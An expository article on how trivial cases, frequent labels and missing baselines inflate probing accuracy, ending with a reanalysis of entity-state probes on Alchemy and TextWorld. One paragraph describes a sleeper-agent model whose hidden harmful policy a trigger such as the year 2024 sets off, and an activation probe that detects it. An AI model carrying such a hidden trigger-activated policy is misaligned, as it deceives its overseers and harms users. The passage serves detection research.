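# How Easy Cases and Simple Baselines Inflate Probing Accuracy in Claims About World Models

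## What a probe measures and what its accuracy is taken to show

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer into an output. A language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, first splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words). At each layer it then computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the network's representations, or activations. Nobody decides in advance what each number should mean, so researchers find out what information the vectors carry by training a second, much smaller model called a probe. The probe learns to predict a chosen property of the input from the vectors alone, such as a word's part of speech or the contents of a box in a story. Its accuracy is the share of test cases in which it predicts the property correctly.

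High probing accuracy is often used as evidence that a network trained only on text has learned a model of the world that the text describes. But the same accuracy can arise for reasons unrelated to such a model, and understanding these reasons requires knowing fairly precisely what a probe computes.

### How researchers train a probe

The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares its small classifiers to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once without affecting what they measure. The experimenter freezes a trained network so that it can no longer change, runs a set of labeled inputs through it, and records the vector at one chosen layer and token for each input. The probe is trained to predict the labels from these vectors and never receives the text itself. The experimenter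 then tests the probe on inputs kept out of its training, and the share it predicts correctly is the held-out accuracy.

*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe, its labelled examples, the network, and the network's training data. But papers usually report that accuracy as a fact about the network.

Many probes are linear. If the vector h contains d numbers and the property has K possible labels, a linear probe consists of a table of weights W, with K rows and d columns, and a list b of K offsets. It computes

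p = softmax(Wh + b).

Each row of W produces a score for one label: multiply every number in h by the matching weight, add up the products, and add the offset. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁ to s_K into probabilities, giving label k the probability

exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

The probe predicts the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts W and b to give the correct labels in the training data high probability.

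A multilayer probe adds one or more hidden layers between its input and output. With one hidden layer, and leaving out the offsets, it computes softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces every negative number with zero. This lets it learn rules that a linear probe's weighted sums can't express, such as "Box 3 if exactly one of these two numbers is high". When the property is a quantity rather than a category, such as a city's latitude, researchers use linear regression instead of the softmax and report R², the share of the variation in the quantity that the predictions account for.

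In an invented example, a story reads, "The coin is in Box 1 and the key is in Box 2. Move the coin from Box 1 to Box 3." The property is the coin's final location, so the correct label is Box 3. Suppose the network has only three numbers per token, where real language models have thousands, and its vector at the last token is h = (2, −1, 0.5). Suppose also that the trained probe has offsets of zero and the weights below.

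| Label | Weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | (0.5, 1, 0) | 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 | 4.7% |
| Box 2 | (−1, 0, 2) | −2 + 0 + 1 = −1 | 1.7% |
| Box 3 | (1, −1, 0) | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 93.6% |

The probe predicts Box 3, correctly. If it does as well on 900 of 1,000 held-out stories, its accuracy is 90%.

The probe's accuracy reflects how easily the probe can extract information about the coin from the vector, which is not, strictly speaking, how much information the vector contains. Alain and Bengio start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Yet their probes did better at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the probes' error rate fell from 77% to 51% over six successive blocks of the same size. They illustrate the difference with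 a photograph of a lion and the same file shown as a page of raw computer code. The code contains everything that is in the picture, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only from the picture.

A linear probe measures how easily a simple rule can extract a property. In the coin story, the words already determine where the coin is, so any vector that preserves the words determines it too. It would be interesting if the network had already worked out the location, so that a weighted sum was enough to extract it.

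### From grammar to described worlds

Belinkov traces the first such experiments to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and other properties. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with a translation network to find out how much grammar it had learned without any being built in. Alain and Bengio had the more practical aims of characterising layers, finding faults in badly built models and following the progress of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between 2016 and 2019 such studies produced a rich catalogue of what can be extracted from activations, much of it about syntax and sentence structure.

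The labels in that work described words and sentences. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed instead for the situation that a text describes. If a chest contains only a key and the next sentence is "You pick up the key", the chest is now empty, although this is never stated. They reported that linear probes could recover such facts, and they called the representations "structured, queryable and manipulable", as expected of a world model in the linguistic theory of meaning. Other groups then probed for board positions in Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the game Othello. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, lists probing claims about the coordinates of cities, the lifetimes of historical figures, the truth of statements, the beliefs of characters in stories, emotion and pain. Gurnee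 and Tegmark, whose probes predicted places and dates, described their findings as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

The phrase "world model" has no agreed definition. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. The next is a map, which can answer questions about a fixed arrangement, followed by an orrery (a mechanical model of the planets with moving parts). The highest is a full simulator, which can also answer what would happen if the sun were heavier. Mitchell places tracking who does what in a story near the orrery. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, the term refers to something more demanding, a model that predicts the effects of actions.

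In the probing literature "world model" mostly has a weaker sense: an internal representation of the state of a described or simulated situation, which the network updates as the situation changes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", have tried to make the state-representing part of this exact. Let w be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into data, f₁ the part of the network up to the layer under study, and g a simple function such as a linear probe. The layer contains a world model if

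g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

at least approximately, where φ is some simple description of the world. In the coin story, w is the arrangement of the boxes, α is the writing of the story, and φ picks out the coin's location. The equation holds if the probe, applied to the activations, gives the place where the coin really is.

This definition does little more than restate high probing accuracy, so the paper adds three conditions to exclude trivial cases. Probing accuracy alone doesn't establish any of them. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could have extracted the same description from the raw input. It is "emergent" only if the description can't simply be read off the output. A network whose task is to print the coin's location will contain that location, so finding it there wouldn't count. A world model is "causal" only if some aspect of the output depends on it.

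*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) sets an even stricter standard. It requires that the properties in question account for most of the variation in the activations before a model counts as having a "linear world model". A probe can score almost perfectly on vectors in which those properties account for only a small part of the variation.

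### The inference and its stakes

Written out in full, the argument from a probe to a world model runs roughly like this:

1. A probe predicts a fact about the described situation from the network's activations, with high accuracy on held-out texts.
2. The probe is too simple to have worked the fact out for itself.
3. So the activations contain the fact in a form that a simple rule can extract.
4. The text does not state the fact, so the network must have computed it.
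5. So the network keeps a record of the situation and draws on that record when it produces text.

Papers seldom spell out how they get from a probe's accuracy to a claim about the network. Barenholtz gives the usual short form, in which researchers take the network to represent a property if the probe succeeds on held-out items. Belinkov found that early papers used several terms for this conclusion, including the "quality" and "readability" of the representations, often without defining them precisely. Only the probe's accuracy is measured. The conclusions drawn from it rest on assumptions about the probe, the texts and the network, which an experimenter has to check separately.

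This matters to people who want to read a model's beliefs from its activations. They hope to learn what the model treats as true independently of what it writes, so that they can detect false answers by comparing the two. But if the true statements in a "truth" probe's training data happen to share certain words, the probe will confidently classify any new statement by its wording. Barenholtz cites two studies in which truth probes failed to generalise in basic ways.

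Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models can have a kind of understanding, including an internal picture of the current state of the world. But they accept that an internal variable can correlate with something without representing it. On the accounts they draw on, the variable must also help cause the model's behaviour towards that thing and help explain the model's success. If a probe detects only a correlate and we treat it as a belief, we attribute to the model a belief it does not have.

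For some purposes, a probe is useful even if it detects only a correlate. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger, such as the year 2024 in the prompt, sets off. The very simple detector took the average difference in activations between pairs of prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, then scored new inputs along that direction. Its AUROC, the chance that a triggered input scores higher than an untriggered one, was above 99%. This is good evidence that the detector works as an alarm on this model, but much weaker evidence about what the model believes. Barez and colleagues accept probes for auditing but consider it inappropriate to evaluate a model's safety from probing results.

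### Other explanations of a high score

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that the raw number has no fixed meaning, because the score a simpler source could achieve varies between datasets. Garg collects several rival explanations from earlier work and adds another, that the property can be predicted from the input. The following list includes these explanations and two more that concern the choice of test cases.

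- Some answers are far more frequent than others. In the box stories that Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used, a box holds at most three of 100 possible objects, so "not in this box" is correct for at least 97 of them.
- Many cases may be easy. If nobody moves the coin in most of the stories, a probe that recovers the opening sentence will usually be right without any change having been followed by the network.
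- The input may contain a cue. If the coin always ends up in the last box that the story mentions, the last box number is enough to predict the label.
- Any network passes some information along, even one with random weights. Kutluozen and colleagues show that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property from enough random features, and Alain and Bengio had already seen the error on handwritten digits fall from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network.
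- The probe may learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observe that if the vectors preserve the whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, and they propose tasks with random labels as a check. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, raised this worry about the first Othello-GPT result: the activations might have been no more than a compressed list of moves, from which a multilayer probe worked out the board.
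- The information may be present but unused. The network and the probe train separately, as Belinkov stresses, so the probe's accuracy leaves open whether the property has any effect on what the network does.

Frequent answers and easy cases are features of the test set, and an experimenter can count them before she trains any probe.

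## How frequent answers and unchanged cases raise an average score

Suppose a researcher tests probes on 1,000 stories like the one about the coin, each with four boxes. In 900 stories nobody moves the coin, and in the other 100 it ends up in a different box. Two very different probes could both score 90% on these stories.

| | Coin stays (900 stories) | Coin moves (100 stories) | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
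| Probe A | 896 correct (99.6%) | 4 correct (4%) | 90% |
| Probe B | 810 correct (90%) | 90 correct (90%) | 90% |

Probe B does equally well whether or not the coin moves. Probe A does little more than recover the opening sentence.

### The average as a weighted sum

Sort the test cases into kinds. Let s₁ be the share of cases of the first kind and a₁ the accuracy on them, and so on for the other kinds. Among N cases, the probe gets N × s₁ × a₁ of the first kind right. Adding up the kinds and dividing by N gives the overall accuracy:

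A = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ.

Probe A's average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.996 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 0.90. The weights are the shares of test stories in which the coin stays put (0.9) and moves (0.1), and whoever wrote the stories chose them. If the coin moved in half of the stories, Probe A would score 52% and Probe B would still score 90%.

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through the two-class version, where the weights are the shares of positive and negative cases. They fix a classifier's accuracy at 80% on positives and 90% on negatives. Its overall accuracy rises from 85% towards 90% as positives get rarer, although the classifier hasn't changed.

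In stories about changing situations, unchanged cases tend to be common because each event affects little. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, note that an operation in their box stories changes at most two of the seven boxes. If each move picked its two boxes at random, 71% of boxes would be untouched after one move, 51% after two and 36% after three. If a study tested every box after each of those three moves, 53% of its cases would be untouched boxes.

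### What an average guarantees about the hard cases

A trivial case is one that a rule can answer without the computation the study claims to detect, for example by repeating the initial state. Let w be the share of trivial cases, a_T the accuracy on them and a_H the accuracy on the rest. Then

A = w·a_T + (1 − w)·a_H,

and solving for the accuracy on the hard cases gives

a_H = (A − w·a_T) / (1 − w).

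The accuracy on trivial cases can't exceed 1, so

a_H ≥ (A − w) / (1 − w).

If 90% of cases are trivial, a probe with an average accuracy of 99% must get at least 90% of the hard cases right, and one with an average of 95% must get at least 50% right. A probe with an average of 90% or less could get every hard case wrong. Kim and Schuster count 87.6% of the cases in Alchemy, a set of texts about beakers of coloured liquid, as trivial. A probe could therefore reach the 75–76% average that Li and colleagues reported without getting any of the remaining cases right.

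The bound describes the worst case, in which the probe gets every trivial case right. Probe B does well on the hard cases despite having the same average as Probe A, so an average below w isn't evidence against a probe either. Judging the probe requires scoring the hard cases separately.

Small differences between high average scores can matter a lot. Each extra point of average accuracy raises the guaranteed minimum by 1/(1 − w) points, which is ten points when w is 0.9. In that case, raising average accuracy from 95% to 97% raises the guaranteed minimum from 50% to 70%.

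### Baselines that use no activations

A baseline is the score of a simple rule that does not use the network's activations. The rules below are ordered roughly by how much of the labels and text they use.

Guessing uniformly among K possible labels scores 1/K, or 25% for four boxes. This score depends on which answers the guesser can choose from. Kim and Schuster's random baseline draws only from objects that appear in the same clauses as the box in question, which makes it much harder to beat than one that draws from all the objects mentioned.

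The **majority-class** rule always gives the most frequent label, so its score is that label's share of the examples. It does at least as well as guessing each label in proportion to its frequency. If 70% of coins end in Box 1 and 10% in each of three other boxes, proportional guessing scores 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%, while always answering "Box 1" scores 70%. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, reports accuracies of 95–97% for probes that classify speech acts (what a speaker does with a sentence, such as asking or promising). The most frequent class makes up 84–96% of the held-out examples.

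Guessing the most frequent answer for each object can score much higher than guessing the same answer for every question. Suppose half the questions are about a coin, which is in Box 1 in 80% of stories, and half are about a key, which is in Box 2 in 80%. In the remaining 20% of stories for each object, its location is spread evenly over the other boxes. No single answer is correct more than 43% of the time, but a rule that uses only the object's name to pick its usual box scores 80%.

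The no-change baseline always answers with the initial state, so its accuracy is the share of cases whose final state equals the initial one. Li and colleagues reported this baseline and another that answers with each entity's most frequent final state. The no-change baseline was more accurate in Alchemy (62.7% versus 32.4%) but less accurate in TextWorld, a generator of text adventure games (74.1% versus 81.8%).

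Suppose that 60% of boxes are unchanged, an instruction such as "Empty Box 2" gives the answer for another 25%, and the remaining 15% require the reader to combine several sentences. A rule that answers "empty" if the last instruction about the box empties it, and otherwise repeats the opening description, scores 85%, far more than either half of the rule scores alone.

In a combined rule, the input has to determine which part applies. If a case instead counted as trivial whenever any rule in a collection got it right, the four rules "always Box 1" to "always Box 4" would make every coin story trivial.

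### One hundred questions about one box

The way a researcher divides a state into questions can skew the answers even when the stories themselves are not skewed. "What is in Box 1?" is one question with many possible answers, but a researcher can instead ask 100 yes-or-no questions, one for each of 100 objects that might be in the box. If a box holds at most m of N objects, always answering "no" scores at least 1 − m/N. That is at least 97% when boxes are limited to three of 100 objects, and 99% when a box holds one.

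Tang and colleagues trained one probe per object in this way, so they also computed a "non-trivial" accuracy over only the objects that the story mentions. This reduces the skew but doesn't remove it. If the objects are spread evenly over seven boxes, six out of seven mentioned objects are outside any given box, so always answering "no" is still right 86% of the time.

Tang and colleagues recognised the problem and added two measures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the objects in the box that the probe reports as present. Precision is the share of the objects it reports as present that are actually in the box. On CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained on computer code, probes that read the box number inside each instruction had a non-trivial accuracy of 88%, with a recall of 29% and a precision of 13%. Probes that read the last word before the answer had a non-trivial accuracy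 of 89%, with a recall of 63% and a precision of 57%. The second set of probes was much better at finding objects, but its accuracy was only one point higher.

### Scores that correct for frequency

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the recalls of all the classes, with equal weight for each class:

BA = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy after rescaling every class to the same size, and that any guesser that ignores the input scores 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Baygin and colleagues give an example with 100 positive cases among 10,000. Always answering "negative" gives 99.0% accuracy and 50% balanced accuracy. A screening model that finds 80 of the positives and raises 495 false alarms has lower accuracy, 94.9%, but higher balanced accuracy, 87.5%.

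But only 14% of that model's alarms are correct. Balanced accuracy stays high because the 495 false alarms are only 5% of the 9,900 negatives. A probe that listed the contents of a box with the same precision would list mostly objects that aren't there.

*Macro-averaged F1* takes such errors into account. For each class, F1 combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and the macro average is the plain mean over classes. In the two sets of probes from Tang and colleagues, the F1 for "present" works out at about 18% and 60%. In a three-class example by Baygin and colleagues, where one class makes up 80% of the cases, accuracy is 89.0% and macro F1 is 70.7%, because F1 on the rarest class is only 44.4%.

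Macro F1 still depends on class frequencies because precision does, so its values aren't directly comparable between test sets. Papers also use the name for two different calculations. Some average the F1 scores, while others average precision and recall first and then combine the two averages. Opitz reports that the results can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz also examined 42 overview papers for recent classification competitions and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their measure.

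*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two sets of labels would reach by chance. As *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) explains, kappa measures agreement between human annotators, and it becomes a score for a classifier if one treats the predictions and the true labels as two annotators. The formula is

κ = (A − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = p₁b₁ + … + p_K b_K,

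where p₁ is the share of cases whose true label is the first one and b₁ is the share for which the probe predicts it. Always giving the same answer makes A equal to p_e, so kappa is zero. Baygin and colleagues compare two tables that both show 85% agreement. With evenly split labels the chance agreement is 0.501 and kappa is 0.700. With skewed labels the chance agreement is 0.780 and kappa is 0.318.

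Kappa has the same form as the bound on hard-case accuracy, with chance agreement in place of the trivial share, but these two quantities can differ greatly. Chance agreement depends only on how often each label occurs and how often the probe predicts it. A rule based on the opening sentence does much better than chance, and kappa does not correct for that advantage. Opitz adds that kappa can rise when a classifier makes an additional error.

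*Exact match* counts a prediction as correct only if every part of it is right. Li and colleagues applied it both to all the facts about one entity and to all the facts about a whole state. For a single box, answering "no" to all 100 questions is correct only when the box is empty. For a whole state, the no-change rule fails on every story whose final state differs from the initial one.

Exact match requires every answer to be right, so it can make a good probe look bad. A probe that is 99% accurate on each of 100 independent questions gets all of them right only 37% of the time. A low score also doesn't show whether the errors fell on the hard parts or the easy ones. Exact match still needs its own baselines, because if the only change in a story is that somebody empties a box, the combined rule gets the whole state right without tracking anything from sentence to sentence.

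### Shortcuts that cross the classes

Balanced accuracy, macro F1 and kappa all correct for label frequency, but not for a shortcut that works equally well for every label.

For example, the 1,000 coin stories could be balanced so that the coin ends in each of the four boxes 250 times. For each box, the coin starts and stays there in 225 stories, is moved there in 25, and is moved away in another 25. The no-change rule then predicts each box 250 times and is right 225 times, so precision and recall are both 90% for every class. The table compares this rule with always answering "no" to the 100 questions about a box that holds three objects. The hard cases are the stories in which the coin is moved and the questions about the three objects in the box.

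| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa | Accuracy on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 97% | 50% | 49% | 0 | 0% |
| No change | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.87 | 0% |

The corrections work against the first rule but not against the second, the no-change rule. To weaken that rule, the researcher has to balance changed and unchanged cases within each class, for example by having the coin move in half of the stories that end in each box. The rule then scores 50%.

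*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes between two kinds of response from a 70-billion-parameter model, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.87. An identical probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller model that had never produced those responses, because the prompts that led to one kind of response were more ambiguous. Differences between the prompts could therefore account for about 60% of the first probe's gain over chance (0.5).

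*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a balanced accuracy of 0.874 to show that a probe separating refusals from wrong answers isn't defaulting to "wrong". For probes that predict whether an answer will be correct, the paper warns that the margin over the majority class overstates the result, and it adds a baseline computed from features of the prompt.

### Reporting each kind of case separately

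The most direct remedy is to report each group's accuracy and its share of the cases alongside the overall average. Kim and Schuster split their results by whether a box's final state differs from its initial state, and by how many operations affected the box. They avoid a single aggregate score because cases with few operations greatly outnumber the others.

A split of this kind can reveal effects that barely change the total. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained small networks on pairs of Othello-like games with different rules. When it disabled the components that distinguish the two games in one network, the probability given to valid moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability given to moves valid only in the wrong game rose from 0.0001 to 0.0115, more than a hundredfold. The paper also scored board probes specifically on the squares where the two sets of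 rules lead to different contents.

Reporting hard cases separately can leave too few of them for a precise score. If a probe gets 50 of 100 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%, assuming the cases are independent. The interval would be wider if cases shared errors, as examples from the same story are likely to do. Kim and Schuster draw 91 test examples from each story, one for every box at every stage.

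Removing the unchanged cases also changes the baselines. When every remaining coin has moved, the initial box is never the answer, so a guesser who knows this chooses among three boxes and scores 33% instead of 25%. A probe that learned to avoid the initial box would do better on the hard cases and fail on the unchanged ones, which is a reason to report accuracy on both. The hard cases may also allow another shortcut, such as choosing the last box mentioned.

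### Trivial for which claim?

Whether a case is trivial depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a network updates its record of a situation, a story about a coin that nobody moves is trivial, because a network that never updates anything would get it right. The same story is the right test of whether a network retains the opening sentence through a long text. For that claim, the trivial cases are those in which a later sentence repeats the coin's location.

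A correct answer on a "trivial" case can't show whether the network tracked the changes or repeated the initial state. If somebody moves the coin to Box 3 and back again, a reader who follows every step and a rule that ignores them all give the same answer. The label "trivial" also doesn't mean that the network found the case easy or used the shortcut. Kim and Schuster found that as more operations intervened, the language model GPT-3 became much less accurate on boxes whose final contents matched their initial contents.

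Which cases count as trivial depends on the claim, so a researcher should decide this before seeing any scores. A critic who first looked at Probe B's 900 correct answers could search for a description that fits most of them, call those cases trivial, and report that the probe fails on the rest. The critic could do this to any probe that makes some mistakes. A defender could similarly discard the failures as badly worded.

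Garg defines the "floor" as the score attainable from a declared simple description of the input, and asks researchers to choose that description based on the scientific question and independently of the probe's results. Where no single choice is clearly right, Garg uses a series of nested baselines, each adding information to the previous one. For the coin stories, the series might start with the object's name, then add the opening sentence, and then the last instruction. A reader who thinks that using the last instruction already amounts to tracking can compare the probe with the baseline that has only the name and opening sentence.

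## The reanalysis of entity-state probes in Alchemy and TextWorld

In 2021 Li and colleagues reported that probes on two language models could give the exact contents of about three-quarters of the beakers after a series of instructions for pouring, draining and mixing. Two years later Kim and Schuster set aside the beakers with easy answers and found that the probe was right for 3.1% of the rest.

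### Two language models and two kinds of text

The two models, BART and T5, had 139 million and 220 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Each has an encoder, which computes a vector for every token of a text, and a decoder, which uses those vectors to write new text. Li and colleagues took versions already trained on large collections of ordinary English and fine-tuned them to continue texts from Alchemy or TextWorld. They then froze the encoders and trained probes on the vectors.

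An Alchemy text opens by listing the contents of seven beakers in a fixed format. The rest of the text is a series of instructions written by people, and the model has to predict the next one. The text never states what the beakers contain after the opening, but knowing this would help the model predict, because people rarely ask anyone to drain an empty beaker. Kim and Schuster give a shortened example with three beakers and the instructions "Pour the last red beaker into beaker 1. Mix."

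| Beaker | At the start | At the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 green | 4 brown | New contents |
| Second | 2 red | 2 red | Unchanged |
| Third | 3 red | Empty | Emptied |

A TextWorld text is the transcript of a game in which a player walks through rooms, opens doors and picks things up. Li and colleagues generated 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds for training and 500 from nine others for testing. The rooms have the same layout in every world, but the objects are in different places. Since the player sees only part of a world, a fact can be true, false or unknown. Li and colleagues trained another BART model to predict the true facts from transcripts, so that they could decide which facts can be inferred from a transcript, and labelled a fact "unknown" wherever that model's prediction was uncertain.

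### How the probe reads a beaker

An ordinary linear probe would need a separate row of weights for every possible state of a beaker. Li and colleagues instead wrote each candidate state as a short sentence and trained the probe to match sentences to beakers. Their probe has three parts:

1. The *proposition embedder* turns a candidate such as "the first beaker has 4 brown" into a vector e, by running the sentence through the same encoder and averaging over its tokens.
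2. The *localizer* chooses which tokens of the text to read and averages their vectors into a single vector r. In Alchemy, these are the eight tokens of the opening that describe the beaker in question.
3. The *classifier* has a table of weights W and a list of offsets b, the only parts of the probe that learn anything. For each candidate it computes

score = e · (Wr + b),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. The probe's answer is the candidate with the highest score.

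The probe is trained to predict a beaker's final contents from the vectors at the sentence that gives its initial contents. This is possible because the encoders process a text in both directions, so the vectors at "the first beaker has 1 green" can also depend on instructions that come later. But this choice makes the initial state particularly easy to predict, because the probe's input comes from the very tokens that spell it out.

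In TextWorld the localizer averages over every mention of the object in a fact, or of both objects if the fact relates two. The classifier then gives the fact three scores, for true, false and unknown.

Probing accuracy depends heavily on the embedder. When Li and colleagues replaced the sentences with lists of features (the beaker's number and the amount of each colour) and trained a small network to embed those lists, accuracy on BART fell from 75.0% to 45.7%, which is worse than always repeating the initial state. A linear probe can therefore read the beakers' contents only in terms of the encoder's own sentence vectors.

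They scored the probe by exact match, both for single entities (a beaker in Alchemy, an object or pair of objects in TextWorld) and for whole states. In the example above, a probe that predicted "1 green, 2 red, empty" would get two of the three entities right and the whole state wrong.

### The published results

The table gives both measures in per cent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for BART and the second for T5.

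| | Alchemy, entities | Alchemy, states | TextWorld, entities | TextWorld, states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe | 75.0 / 75.5 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 95.2 / 96.9 | 48.7 / 53.8 |
| Pretrained only, no fine-tuning | 69.3 / 74.1 | 1.1 / 4.3 | 91.1 / 94.3 | 23.2 / 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned only, no pretraining | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| No change | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
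| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The main probe beats every baseline on every measure, and pretraining on ordinary text contributes more than fine-tuning. Li and colleagues concluded that the pretrained representations "model state changes". They also considered whether the probe could be matching words. In Alchemy, a true sentence about a beaker's final contents repeats the opening's wording only if the beaker hasn't changed. They therefore treated the no-change rule's performance as a measure of how well word matching could do, and the probe did better.

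This comparison does establish something. If the unchanged beakers are the only trivial cases, their share w is 0.627, and BART's average of 0.750 guarantees an accuracy on the changed beakers of at least

(0.750 − 0.627) / (1 − 0.627) = 0.33.

The real figure was higher. An appendix to the paper reports error rates on BART of 13.3% for unchanged beakers and 44.6% for changed ones, so the probe got 55.4% of the changed beakers right. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the beakers gives the published average: 0.627 × 0.867 + 0.373 × 0.554 = 0.750. Readers of the 2021 paper therefore had fair reason to think the network was following changes at least some of the time.

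### Two-thirds of the changed beakers were empty

Kim and Schuster, with whom Li had shared model outputs, examined the final states of the beakers whose contents had changed. Because an instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, 62.7% still had their initial contents when the probe was tested. Of all beakers, 32.4% ended empty, but some of these had been empty from the start. Those that began with liquid and ended empty made up 24.9% of all beakers and two-thirds of the changed ones.

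An instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker" often reveals the answer, so Kim and Schuster also counted these cases as trivial, which brought the trivial share to 87.6%. The remaining 12.4% are beakers like the first one in the example, which ended up with some liquid but not what they had started with. Kim and Schuster scored the two groups separately.

| Beakers | Share | Accuracy | Contribution to the average |
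|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged or emptied | 87.6% | 86.8% | 76.0 points |
| New contents | 12.4% | 3.1% | 0.4 points |
| All | 100% | | 76.4 points |

The total is about one percentage point above the published 75.0% and 75.5%. Kim and Schuster don't explain the gap, but it doesn't affect the result. Out of 1,000 beakers, the probe gets about 764 right, and about four of those have new contents.

With w at 0.876 instead of 0.627, the guaranteed minimum for T5 disappears, because (0.755 − 0.876) / 0.124 is negative. A probe on these texts would need an average above 87.6% before we could tell from the average alone that it got any hard beaker right.

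The test set looks large enough to trust the 3.1%. In the appendix, BART's error rate is 11.3% after one instruction, 24.7% after two, 30.4% after three and 33.4% after four. These rates average 25.0%, which is the overall error rate, so the test set probably contains equal numbers of examples of each length. With 245 test sequences, that would make 980 states and 6,860 beakers. About 850 of those beakers would be hard, and the probe would have got roughly 26 of them right.

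The same appendix reports that when the probe on BART was wrong, it repeated the beaker's initial state 36.8% of the time and answered "empty" the other 63.2%. So every wrong answer was one of the two trivial answers. If Kim and Schuster's split also holds for BART, almost every correct answer was too, and the two papers' figures imply that over 99% of the probe's answers were either "as before" or "empty". *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (Toshniwal, 2022) counts 210 possible states for a beaker in this setup.

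### Possible reasons for the 3.1%

A failure to track the liquid is only one explanation of the low score. The hard cases also require arithmetic and some knowledge of colours, as Kim and Schuster point out. To get the first beaker in the example right, the network has to add one unit to three and apply the rule that mixing red and green liquid gives brown. If its vectors recorded that the third beaker's liquid had been poured into the first, but not that the mixture was brown, exact match would still count the answer as wrong.

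The vectors may also contain the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read. Li and colleagues trained a full BART decoder to write out the final state from the frozen encoder's vectors, and it got 53.5% of whole states right, against 7.6% for the linear probe. With a randomly initialised encoder, the decoder got none right. They took this to suggest that the network might encode some of the state non-linearly. But a decoder that expressive could have learned to follow the instructions during its own training.

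Kim and Schuster wrote only that the results give no conclusive evidence of non-trivial tracking, and that it was unclear whether the test or the models were at fault.

### Why whole-state scores don't settle it

Li and colleagues discussed the whole-state scores first. The contrast looks much sharper there, with the probes at 7.6% and 14.3% and both simple rules at zero. But the rules had almost no chance of scoring above zero. Every tested state follows at least one instruction that changes something, so the rule that repeats the opening state always gets at least one beaker wrong. The other rule guesses the most frequent final state, "empty", for every beaker, so it is right only if all seven end up empty, which is very unlikely.

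A rule that combined the two answers could do much better, because it could get a whole state right whenever every beaker is either unchanged or emptied.

The published figures imply that at least 13.2% of states contain no hard beakers. Hard beakers are 12.4% of the total, so a state with seven beakers contains 7 × 0.124 = 0.868 of them on average. If no state contained more than one, 86.8% of states would contain one and 13.2% would contain none. If some states contain two or more, fewer states contain any, and the share with none is above 13.2%. BART's 7.6% is well below this minimum. T5's 14.3% is slightly above it, but the minimum would rise to 14.3% if only about one state in ninety contained two hard beakers. Pouring part of one beaker into another can produce two at once.

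A probe that never got a hard beaker right could therefore have achieved both whole-state scores. This is an inference from the counts, since neither paper reports whole-state accuracy separately for states with and without hard beakers. Neither team tested directly whether the probe depends on the word "drain", for example by rewording the instructions. The closest evidence is BART's error rate, which was 25.3% on texts with draining, 31.4% with pouring and 33.3% with mixing. Part of that difference arises because draining is more common in short texts. Kim and Schuster made the same objection about "drain" to an experiment in which Li and colleagues swapped representations between texts.

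### What the probe did pick up

Li and colleagues had themselves published the no-change baseline and the higher error rate on changed beakers. The 87.6% is the share of beakers for which one of two answers is right. A working rule would still have to choose between those answers, so the 87.6% is not the score of any such rule.

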